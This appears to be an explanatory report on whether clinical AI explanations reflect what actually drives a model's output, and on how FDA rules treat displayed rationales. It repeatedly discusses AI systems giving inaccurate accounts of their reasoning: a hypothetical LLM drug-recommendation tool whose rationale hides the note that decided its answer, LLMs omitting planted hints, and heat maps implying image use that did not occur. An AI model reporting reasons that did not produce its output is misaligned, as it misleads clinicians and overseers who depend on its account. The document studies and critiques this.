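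The scores depend on the average they start from. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) shows a patient whose scores sum to −0.19, about 36% below the average risk. That implies an average risk of roughly 53%, so a patient with scores near zero would still have about a 50% risk. The guide warns that the "average" patient may not resemble a typical clinical case.

The sign of a score matters as well as its size, because it shows the clinician whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with the effects of altering 116 internal features of a language model. The scores tracked the size of the effects modestly, with correlations just under 0.3, but did not track their direction. Risk models with a few clinical inputs are much simpler, so this result may not apply to them.

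Some displays make it hard to distinguish what changes the model's output from what changes the patient's risk. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave SHAP summary plots 4.5 out of 5 for clarity and usefulness. They also read, for example, that lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would cut the risk by 15%. The model's prediction may fall by that much, but only a treatment trial could show that the patient's risk would too.

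### Why two methods can disagree about the same patient

Suppose a model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk for each year of age and 2 points for each unit of lactate. A patient is 30 years older than average, with lactate one unit above average. The gradient is 0.2 for age and 2 for lactate, so lactate ranks first. SHAP gives age 6 points and lactate 2, so age ranks first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, while SHAP measures how much each input moves this patient's predicted risk away from the average. The gradient ranking also depends on the units, and age would tie with lactate if age were recorded in decades.

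Correlated laboratory values cause a harder problem. Blood levels of creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose both are high in the same half of patients and normal in the rest. A model uses only creatinine and predicts a 30% risk when it is high and 10% when it is normal, so its average prediction is 20%. The patient has high levels of both.

To calculate Shapley scores, the software has to fill in values for the features it leaves out, and there are two common ways to do so.

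| Source of the missing value | Creatinine's score | Urea's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any patient | +10 | 0 |
| Patients with the same result on the other test | +5 | +5 |

Drawing from any patient correctly shows that the model ignores urea. But it creates records that no real patient has, with one test high and the other normal, and a more complex model may behave erratically on them. Drawing from similar patients keeps the records realistic but gives urea half the credit, although the model never used it.

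A second model that read only urea would make the same predictions for all these patients, but the scores in the table's top row would swap, so the ambiguity doesn't come only from the software.

Chapagai and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement on chest X-rays, using Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. They calculated how strongly each explanation concentrated on the chest and compared the results across images. For a standard network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), but LIME differed from both. For a vision transformer, a newer design, LIME and SHAP agreed, but Grad-CAM agreed with neither (0.08 to 0.22). A hospital that sees only one coloured overlay cannot tell which of these situations applies.

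### Scrambling what the model has learned

A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and they hold everything it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of an object-recognition network with random numbers in 17 steps, starting from the output layer, and redrew the heat maps as they went. If a heat map reflects what the network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced.

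The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same throughout. Maps from these last two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps, although the pattern of positive and negative values had already disappeared. People could easily have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working model.

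The check is less decisive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the check. Passing also doesn't show that a map highlights the right parts of the image. Chapagai and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps passed comfortably, which shows only that they depend on the trained weights.

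### Why agreement with a radiologist is the wrong test

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) is the best-known medical comparison of heat maps with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined the abnormalities on chest X-rays, and a separate group marked the same images. The researchers counted a hit when the brightest point of a heat map, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the outline.

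Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but its hit rate was 29% worse than the radiologists' on average (interval 15% to 43%). The gap was widest for lung lesions. The model was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the map hit the device only 36% of the time. Chapagai and colleagues got a similar result in 2026, when maps hit 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

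Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the map or the model could cause a miss. A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, which may not be the part of the image the model used. Suppose a model predicts heart failure from a label in the corner of the film that marks a portable scanner. A faithful map would highlight the corner and be scored as a miss, while a misleading map that highlighted the heart would be scored as a hit. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures plausibility, as do clinicians' ratings of heat maps. *PulmoX-Net* reports an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5 for 100 maps, all from images that the model had classified correctly.

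In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured localization and faithfulness separately on brain MRI. They trained a tumour classifier to keep its heat maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The share of tumours the maps hit rose from 27% to 36%. But on three faithfulness tests, which remove or restore the highlighted areas, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. With or without the extra training, the classifier identified over 94% of pituitary tumours, while its maps hit fewer than 13% of them. Earlier research had shown that models can predict tumour type in this dataset without using the tumour, so some of the maps that missed may correctly show what the classifier used.

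### Do heat maps look wrong when the model is wrong?

Perhaps a clinician doesn't need a fully faithful map, only one that looks odd when the model has made a mistake. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 decisions per model at the training hospital and two external sites. Roughly half to two thirds of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms. The researchers scored each map by how far its heat was concentrated on the chest, then asked how well that score separated correct flags from false ones. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for the standard network:

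| Site | Heat map score | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, US | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford, US | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Adding the heat map score to a detector already based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse. Errors were slightly more likely when maps were more concentrated at the training hospital, but less likely in Hanoi.

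This scoring is lenient, because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as concentrated on the chest. A radiologist might notice the error, but the researchers did not test readers. Their result is stronger evidence against automatic monitoring of heat maps than against a radiologist's judgement.

### Hiding parts of the image

The image equivalent of an ablation test is to cover part of the scan and see whether the output changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, did this with vision-language models, which are LLMs that also accept images. They divided chest X-rays into 256 patches, covered one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. They then compared these shifts with a heat map of the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input feeds into the next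 step.

For MedGemma, the correlation was −0.10, so the highlighted patches mattered slightly less than the others. On a second set of X-rays, it was 0.06. On both sets, the map gave almost no indication of which patches affected the answer. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer 99% of the time when it had only the text of the question. Its heat maps are therefore misleading, because they imply that the model used the X-ray when it hardly did.

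The contrast between ordinary X-ray classifiers and vision-language models is weaker than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest. They argue that the classifiers pass their protocol, which would make the problem specific to vision-language models. But they used the classifiers mainly to check agreement with radiologists' marks and give no patch-covering correlation for them. One classifier's maps hit the marks 37.5% of the time, compared with 51% for the best MedGemma maps.

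Covering tests also depend on what the researcher uses as a cover. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in order of importance and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where a lower number means a more faithful map. With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beat a random order, scoring 0.347 against 0.355. When they removed the patches from the network's computation instead, the same maps clearly beat it, scoring 0.336 against 0.512. Grad-CAM was among the best two methods with all four kinds of removal, so the choice of cover affected the size of its advantage more than its rank.

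Heat maps seem better than written rationales at exposing a planted cue, at least when the cue is visible. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model trained on pictures in which a white square in the corner marked every car. On marked pictures, the gradient map pointed to the square 96% of the time and Grad-CAM 100%, whereas ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned a planted hint. The comparison is loose, since a square in a fixed corner is about the easiest cue for a map to show. Heat maps have also exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, according to *RoentMod* (2025), but only after experts had reviewed large sets of maps. Developers can do that kind of review, but a clinician looking at one patient's scan can't.

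### Models whose displayed reasons are the computation

Developers can also make an opaque model's explanations look benign, regardless of what drives its output. An inherently interpretable model leaves less room for this because it needs no separate explanation. CURB-65, a score for the severity of pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. An 80-year-old with raised urea and fast breathing scores 3. Software that displays those three items shows the whole calculation, and removing any one of them lowers the score to 2. Caruana and colleagues' additive models work similarly but with more detailed scores. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like these.

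The guarantee covers only the arithmetic. The points can still be wrong, as the asthma rule showed, and so can the inputs. Suppose an LLM fills in the "confusion" item from the notes and relies on a colleague's passing remark. The display will correctly show one point for confusion, but the clinician won't know that the point is based on that remark.

Some designs have a similar gap inside the model. A concept-bottleneck model first estimates named concepts, such as whether a lung nodule has spiky edges, and then bases its prediction on those estimates. An opaque network produces the estimates. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* describes a version that also passes unnamed features to the final prediction. To find out whether the named concepts influenced the result, its developers had to alter them while holding the unnamed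 features fixed. The same kind of experiment is needed to test an LLM's rationale.

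## When does showing the basis for a recommendation exempt software from FDA device rules?

The FDA normally regulates software as a medical device if it helps diagnose or treat patients. But a text-based tool can be exempt if, among other conditions, it is meant to let a health professional review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a reason to display an explanation whether or not anyone has tested it. Neither Congress nor the FDA has clearly said whether the basis shown must be what actually produced the recommendation.

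### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a software function is not a device if its intended purpose meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
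2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

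Software that meets all four criteria is non-device CDS. If a product contains both exempt functions and device functions, the FDA regulates only the device functions, although it may consider how the exempt ones affect them.

Criterion 1 rules out software that draws a heat map on a chest X-ray, because the software has to analyse the image. It also rules out programs that read the waveform of a heart tracing or a stream of glucose readings. But an exempt tool may analyse a radiologist's written report or a single blood glucose result, which the FDA counts as medical information in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The exemption that depends on showing a basis is therefore open mainly to tools that work from text and individual results. Those tools are the most likely to use an LLM, whose written rationales are harder to test than a formula.

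The middle two criteria exclude fewer of these tools. Under Criterion 2, the FDA wants the relevance of patient information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines, textbooks and peer-reviewed studies. Software fails Criterion 3 if it advises patients instead of professionals, or if it directs the professional to a specific action. It can give the professional a list of options, even a ranked one.

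### What the FDA recommends under Criterion 4

The FDA recommends that developers provide four types of information. All of it can go in the software, and most of it can go in the labelling instead. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer may take another approach if it still enables the professional to review the basis for the software's output. The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of what the developer of the drug A tool might provide.

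| FDA recommendation | Drug A tool |
|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patients | For hospital doctors choosing antibiotics for stable adults with pneumonia |
| Inputs, their relevance and the data quality needed | Diagnoses, test results, past treatment and clinical notes from the record |
| Plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation studies | An LLM, the hospitals that supplied test cases, and how often specialists agreed with it |
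| Patient-specific information, including what is unknown | Recent hospital stay, earlier antibiotics, no recent kidney test on file |

The FDA adds that clinicians will understand the basis better if they can see "how the logic was applied for the patient". It suggests showing how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline, or how the patient compares with a reference database. This is the closest the guidance comes to recommending an explanation of the individual output. But the FDA presents it as helpful to clinicians and does not include it in its numbered recommendations.

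Software for urgent decisions remains a device even if it shows the basis for its recommendations. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review that basis, so it counts alarms for stroke or sepsis as devices. The drug A tool could fail for this reason if doctors used it for pneumonia patients who needed antibiotics immediately. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not defined which decisions are too urgent, though one FDA example includes predicting a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

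The FDA also says that developers may sometimes need usability testing to check whether their display meets Criterion 4. It does not say which products need this testing or what the test should measure. A usability test could show that doctors notice the rationale, understand it and find the cited facts in the record, but not that those facts caused the recommendation, because people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it.

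### The worked examples

The FDA gives three examples of software that satisfies Criterion 4. One lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by applying practice guidelines to the patient's diagnosis, test results and demographics. The clinician sees which guidelines the software uses, how the patient's information matches the criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected input was missing.

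Another program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. The developer identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each one, and shows which studies most closely match the patient. The clinician also sees the warnings from each drug's approved labelling and the basis for the ranking.

The simplest example uses only a patient's age and average daily steps to suggest follow-up for chronic lung disease. The software compares the patient's activity with that of similar patients, describes how the algorithm analyses the two inputs, and flags days with no step data.

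In all three examples, the displayed basis can also be a good account of how the software works. A program that applies a guideline's criteria can show exactly those criteria, and few hidden factors could influence a program with two inputs. None of the examples resembles an LLM that reads a whole patient record and then writes its reasons.

Two further examples fail Criterion 4 for different kinds of reasons. The first is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and other parts of the record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA objects that the clinician cannot tell which information the software considers or judge whether the results apply to other patients. It also objects that the clinician has no way to understand what drove the output, which it describes as "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

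The other failing tool ranks treatments for depression. Its inputs are clear, but the clinician cannot get the full study reports and does not learn which studies best match the patient or what warnings apply. The FDA is mostly asking for better medical evidence here.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The current guidance replaced the 2022 edition of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*. These are the changes that matter most for displayed explanations:

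| Subject | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Fail Criterion 3 | Some appear among the examples of software the FDA does not intend to regulate |
| Urgent decisions | Fail Criteria 3 and 4 | Fail Criterion 4 |
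| Account of the method | A summary of "the logic or methods" | A summary of "the general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
| Background information | Inputs, algorithm logic or methods, datasets and validation | "Underlying sources" |

The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over software that gives a single recommendation, meaning it chooses not to apply rules it could apply. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails Criterion 3 and that the FDA could withdraw its discretion. The software therefore remains a device in law, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* overstates the change by describing it as potentially non-device CDS. Its device status matters for the rules on misleading labelling.

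The drug A tool looks much like the FDA's example of software that recommends one antibiotic, but it may not qualify. Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and the tester found that the tool chose a different drug when the colleague's note was removed. If both drugs were clinically appropriate for the patient, the developer might have to show a list of options.

The treatment of urgent decisions changed less than Covington's description suggests. The 2022 edition already included the restriction under both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4, although Covington describes it as an addition to Criterion 4.

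The revised wording on method and background information matters more for faithfulness. Gonzalez and Newberger think the disclosures called for in 2022 were virtually impossible to make, and they welcome letting companies give a more general account that protects proprietary technology. The FDA also now warns against information overload and tells developers to put the most decision-relevant information first. That is sensible for busy clinicians, but it gives developers more freedom to decide what to leave out. However, the FDA kept its remark about how the logic was applied and its objection to the mammogram tool, so it has not abandoned the idea that clinicians should learn what influenced a recommendation.

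The revision also moved the discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4 and dropped the warning about single outputs. Cooley criticises the FDA for still supporting its concern about automation bias with only one paper, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. It is fair to criticise the paper's age, but that does not show that the concern is wrong.

The FDA published this revision on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. It reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The reissue, which is the current version, made no other policy changes.

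### What the FDA has done about LLM-based tools since then

The guidance mentions AI once, listing "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might describe, although Gonzalez and Newberger write that it does not specifically mention AI. None of its examples involves an LLM, and Covington is right that developers of medical chatbots for clinicians got no direct answer about how to meet the criteria.

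In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on AI that generates text or other content. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy, so the January text still applies to LLM-based tools. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public in the paper. Lenz also describes a possible framework that rates a function's risk by how far it directs or takes action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

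That framework does not settle which functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical gap for developers and says formal policy could take months or years. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA's discussion paper classes a score for future cardiovascular risk as informational and non-directive, the lowest position on the scale of activity. In January, the FDA had used a similar score as an example of software it does not intend to regulate. Developers cannot tell from the two FDA documents whether adding generative AI to such a score would change its regulatory status.

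The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the general approach in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asks the FDA to exclude functions that don't meet the legal definition of a device. If the FDA agrees, the reading of Criterion 4 will determine whether the new framework applies to many LLM-based tools.

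Hospitals are moving ahead before this question is settled. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December 2026 that OpenEvidence was offering hospitals free systemwide use of its AI-based CDS platform.

### Two meanings of "basis"

The basis for a recommendation could mean the medical evidence that supports it, such as the patient's history, a guideline or a clinical trial. It could also mean whatever led the software to make the recommendation. For the kidney disease tool, the two are the same, because the software applies the guideline it displays. With an LLM, they can differ, because it can explain how a patient matches a guideline even when something else in the record determined its answer.

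Congress did not define "basis". Reading it as the evidence that supports a recommendation fits the stated purpose of Criterion 4, which is to keep the clinician from relying primarily on the software. A doctor who confirms from the patient's record and the guideline that a drug is suitable has made an independent judgement, and does not need to know how the software produced its recommendation.

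The causal reading fits the words "basis for such recommendations", since the recommendations are the software's. An older provision in section 520 also gives this reading some support. It requires an expert committee that advises the FDA on a device to publish a summary of the information that was "the basis for" its recommendation. Here the basis seems to be the information the committee actually relied on, so a good argument it never considered would not count. This support is not decisive, because the provision requires a summary of safety and effectiveness information but not an account of how the committee weighed it.

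The FDA's language supports both readings. The phrase "underlying sources" and the missing study reports in the depression example concern the evidence for a recommendation. The phrase "key variables that influenced the recommendations" and the request that developers identify the inputs used to generate a recommendation concern its causes. The 2026 revision moved the guidance towards evidence but kept the causal language. The most natural interpretation is that the FDA wants some of each and has not considered what should happen when the evidence supporting a recommendation is not what caused it.

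### Drug A under both readings

In this example, the patient is stable, the developer has provided everything in the earlier table, and drug A is the only point in dispute. The clinician reads the rationale, finds the hospital stay and the earlier antibiotics in the record, and checks that a guideline supports drug A for such patients.

On the evidence reading, the tool passes Criterion 4 because both facts are true and relevant and the clinician has reviewed them independently. It passes even though it would have recommended drug A without those facts.

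On the causal reading, the tool has not enabled the clinician to review the basis for this recommendation, because the two facts the clinician reviewed did not affect the output and the clinician has not seen the note that did. The developer disclosed that the tool reads clinical notes, but that general disclosure does not identify the words "started on drug A" in what may be many pages of notes.

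The tool might still keep its exemption after one failure. The criteria apply to a software function and its intended purpose, and the same tool may report its reasons accurately for most patients. Neither the statute nor the guidance sets a share of unfaithful rationales above which the function becomes a device. The ablation tests described earlier could not yet reliably measure how often a tool's rationales are unfaithful, because redundant facts and random variation distort the results.

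### Does anything require the displayed basis to be faithful?

No provision of the exemption expressly requires a tool's stated reasons to be faithful. The FDA's recommendations on validation concern how well the algorithm or its recommendations perform, so a tool could have excellent results and still give unfaithful reasons. The closest the FDA comes to a faithfulness requirement is its statement that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", but that statement is about what goes into the software. The drug A tool received the complete record and left the note out only when it wrote its reasons.

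Because the statute focuses on intended purpose, it is harder to read as requiring that rationales be faithful. A developer who has never run an ablation test can sincerely intend a rationale to help clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. The exemption gives developers a small reason not to run the test, because finding that the rationale often omits what mattered would make that intention harder to defend if "basis" means what caused the recommendation.

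Congress let the FDA bring an exempt function back under device rules if the agency finds that using it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA must publish its evidence and a proposed order, then allow at least 30 days for comment. In making the finding, it must consider whether a professional has "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation. Because this factor covers the clinician's real situation as well as the developer's purpose, tests showing that rationales conceal decisive facts could count. But the power is designed for serious dangers and would be a slow way to police ordinary cases in which the stated reason isn't the real one. Even without such a finding, the FDA can regulate software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device.

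### If the clinician can check the sources

One argument for ignoring the model's internals is that doctors can judge each other's advice without knowing what prompted it. A family doctor who receives a specialist's letter recommending a drug can check the patient's history and the guideline the letter cites. The doctor does not need to know whether a colleague's remark first gave the specialist the idea. The patient should get the drug if the evidence is good, and an accurate account of the specialist's thinking would not improve poor evidence.

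A requirement to trace the cause of each output could also face a legal objection, because Congress asked for a review of the basis for a recommendation and did not mention algorithms or their inner workings. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought some of the FDA's conditions had no foundation in the statute, and the same could be said of this requirement. Few developers of LLM-based tools could meet it today.

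Developers can also make the evidence easier to judge. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, describes a feature that rates medical literature using GRADE, an established framework for assessing evidence quality. A doctor who sees that a recommendation is based on weak studies can discount it without knowing anything about the model.

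This argument works well when the clinician checks the whole case, but less well when the clinician checks only what the software displays, because the software selected that evidence. If the colleague had missed an allergy, as in the earlier example, the doctor could check the hospital stay, the previous antibiotics and the guideline, find them all correct, and still give a dangerous drug.

Clinicians doubt that they should do all the checking. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they say the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups were commenting on regulated devices, but their argument seems stronger for exempt software, which the FDA does not review before clinicians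 use it.

So the evidence reading reasonably describes what a doctor needs to judge whether drug A is suitable, but it is a less convincing reason to exempt a tool that selects which evidence the doctor sees.

### The incentive to display a rationale

The developer in the mammogram example could answer all three of the FDA's objections by listing the inputs, describing the datasets properly and adding a panel that names the key variables behind each recommendation. The tool could then fall outside device regulation without any change to its algorithm.

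For an LLM-based tool, the panel is the easiest of those additions, since the developer can instruct the model to give its reasons. Testing whether those reasons are faithful takes many runs on edited records, and the FDA does not ask for such tests. A developer who ran them, found the rationales unreliable and removed them from the screen would be in a worse legal position than a competitor who never checked, because the product would show less of the basis for its recommendations and look more like the mammogram tool that failed.

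The incentive to add a rationale has limits. A rationale cannot exempt software that analyses images, advises patients or supports urgent decisions. A developer could instead display the guideline and the studies as supporting evidence and state plainly that they may not have driven the output. On the evidence reading, that display could satisfy Criterion 4 without misleading anyone. But it would not answer the FDA's objection about key variables, so a developer worried about that objection would still have a reason to add the rationale.

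## What do device guidance and health-record rules ask explanations to show?

A developer whose software counts as a medical device usually has to give the FDA evidence about it before selling it. The FDA's main recommendations on that evidence for AI devices include one short passage about explanations. In it, the FDA warns that explanations can mislead users and tells developers to validate them through "appropriate testing", but doesn't name a test. Most of the other recommendations concern the device's accuracy and whether users understand it. The US certification rule for electronic health records covers less. Under that rule, developers must describe a predictive model but don't have to explain why it gave a particular patient a particular result.

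### A draft since January 2025

The recommendations are in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January 2025. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version only on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made the final version a top priority on 1 October 2026, to finish within 12 months. The guidance was still a draft then, so its wording on explanations could change.

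Even the final version will contain only recommendations. The binding duties come from statute and regulations, and two are relevant here. Labelling for a prescription device must let a licensed practitioner use it safely and for its intended purposes, and manufacturers must validate a device's design against defined user needs. Neither duty mentions explanations. If a developer listed "the doctor learns which facts drove this recommendation" as a user need, it would have to show that the device met it. But the developer writes the list, and could instead include "the doctor finds the reasons helpful", which is much easier to satisfy.

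The recommendations still matter, because FDA reviewers can ask for more information about any submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Any explanation these devices display is therefore more likely to be a heat map or a score than a written rationale.

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any device built on an LLM. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no evidence of an authorised generative AI device. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers with FDA submissions, cites UpDoc as an example in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. The two sources may be using different definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer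 around a fixed protocol. If the protocol determines the recommendation, the software can show the exact rule it applied, as the kidney disease tool in the FDA's earlier example does.

### What belongs on the screen and in the labelling

The FDA asks developers to show what users will see, for instance through screenshots, sample reports or a recorded demonstration. It also asks them to describe how configurable elements, such as a heat map that users can switch on and off, might affect users' decisions, but it does not require them to measure the effect.

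The recommended labelling mostly describes the model as a whole, including its inputs, degree of automation, the sources and size of its training and test data, accuracy with confidence intervals, results for important subgroups, and known limitations. Two items relate more closely to individual results. The developer should explain what the output means and how to use it, as well as any "additional metrics or visualizations" that add context. For a heat map, a line such as "red areas influenced the result most" would seem to be enough, even if no one had checked that it was true.

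The request for "all known limitations" gives developers another reason not to test their rationales, since a bad result would be a limitation to disclose.

FDA reviewers get far more detail than clinicians do. The FDA asks for a model description detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. But a reviewer who knew how the drug A tool was built would still need to run it on edited records to find out why it recommended drug A for one patient.

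The FDA also reports that including appropriate transparency information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device. This willingness is a poor measure of the information's quality, because a false but convincing rationale could increase it just as much as a true one.

### What "appropriate testing" could mean

The FDA discusses explanations in an appendix about designing for transparency. It writes that explainability tools can increase users' confidence in an output, but "could also significantly mislead users" if the developer has not designed them well and validated them for their intended users.

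Validating a tool for its users suggests testing it with people, such as by checking whether radiologists understand a heat map. But such a test would not detect a false account of what the device did, which is an obvious way to mislead someone.

The FDA's definition of validation, taken from its quality regulations, offers a way to choose between these readings. It calls for objective evidence that a product can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific intended use, so the right test depends on what the explanation is for. If a developer presents a heat map as showing which areas the model used, the evidence should include something like the covering tests described earlier. If the map is only meant to help a radiologist find a nodule, agreement with radiologists' outlines might be enough. This is probably the best argument that the draft already calls for faithfulness testing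 in some cases. However, the FDA does not make this argument, and a developer could avoid the harder test by claiming the more modest purpose.

In its appendix on usability, the FDA acknowledges that users can follow a simple decision tree, but that it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network completely. Users may then be unable to verify its recommendations easily. The FDA proposes testing whether users can find, understand and apply the information they receive. One method it suggests is a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. It expects a formal human factors study only when a mistake in using the device could cause serious harm. For other devices, usability testing is one way developers can show that they have controlled a risk.

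As with usability testing under Criterion 4, good results would not show that the cited facts caused the output. Making the drug A rationale clearer would only make doctors more confident in a false account.

### Looking for wrong reasons through accuracy

The FDA recognises that a model can be right for the wrong reason, and gives the example of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the melanomas. A model can learn to detect the ruler, and it will look accurate if the test photographs have the same flaw. The draft therefore recommends testing on data from hospitals that did not supply the training data. At least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, with separate results for different patient groups and equipment.

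This should catch the tool's reliance on the ruler if other hospitals photograph skin differently. It probably wouldn't catch the problem with drug A, because doctors write notes in every hospital. The tool could copy their choices at all three sites and score well as long as those choices were usually right. Its accuracy would drop only when the colleague was wrong or hadn't written anything yet, and an ordinary test set might contain few such cases.

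For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the FDA usually relies on reader studies, which compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. That performance is closer to what matters for patients than the model's accuracy alone. But clinicians using the device normally see its output and explanation together, so any improvement could come entirely from the output. Isolating the effect of an explanation such as a heat map would require another group that sees the output without it, which the draft does not ask for.

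The FDA also encourages studies that repeat a measurement under the same conditions to see how much the output varies. Such studies would give faithfulness tests a baseline that several of the ablation tests described earlier lacked.

### Principles that several regulators share

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles cover who needs information, why they need it, what to include, where and when to provide it, and how to design it around users.

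The three regulators define a device's logic as information about how it reached an output, or the basis for a decision or action. They define explainability as the degree to which someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand. Read literally, this definition seems to require faithfulness, because a false rationale doesn't explain the logic, however clear it is. But the regulators measure explainability by how understandable the explanation is and propose no way to check that it is true. The word "basis" is also ambiguous, as it is in Criterion 4, because it could mean either the supporting evidence or the cause. And the regulators ask developers to communicate the logic only when it is available, so a developer who can't explain an output can leave the explanation out.

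The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their approaches, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025, building on a 2021 set from the same three regulators. Most concern engineering, data and monitoring. The seventh covers testing the clinician and the AI together in the setting where they will work, and the FDA uses the 2021 version to support reader studies. The ninth covers giving users clear, essential information. The 2021 version of the ninth included the basis for decision-making "when available", but again set no test of whether the stated basis is the real one.

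The transparency principles and the 2021 machine learning principles do not bind developers. They matter mainly because the regulators who wrote them also write the guidance and review the products. The FDA cites both as earlier steps towards its draft guidance.

RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that British and American officials at a conference in Boston described their work on frameworks better suited to generative AI. That work could eventually affect written rationales, but it has not yet changed the guidance on explanations in the 2024 principles.

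### Ten proposed tests for generative AI

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI gives the best indication of what it might ask of LLM-based devices. Innolitics lists the ten areas the paper proposes for testing:

- recognising emergencies and escalating them
- staying within the intended scope
- expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians
- clinical knowledge
- gathering and analysing information
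- calculations such as drug doses
- communication
- consistency across repeated runs and reworded questions
- performance in different groups of patients
- safe planning and use of other software tools

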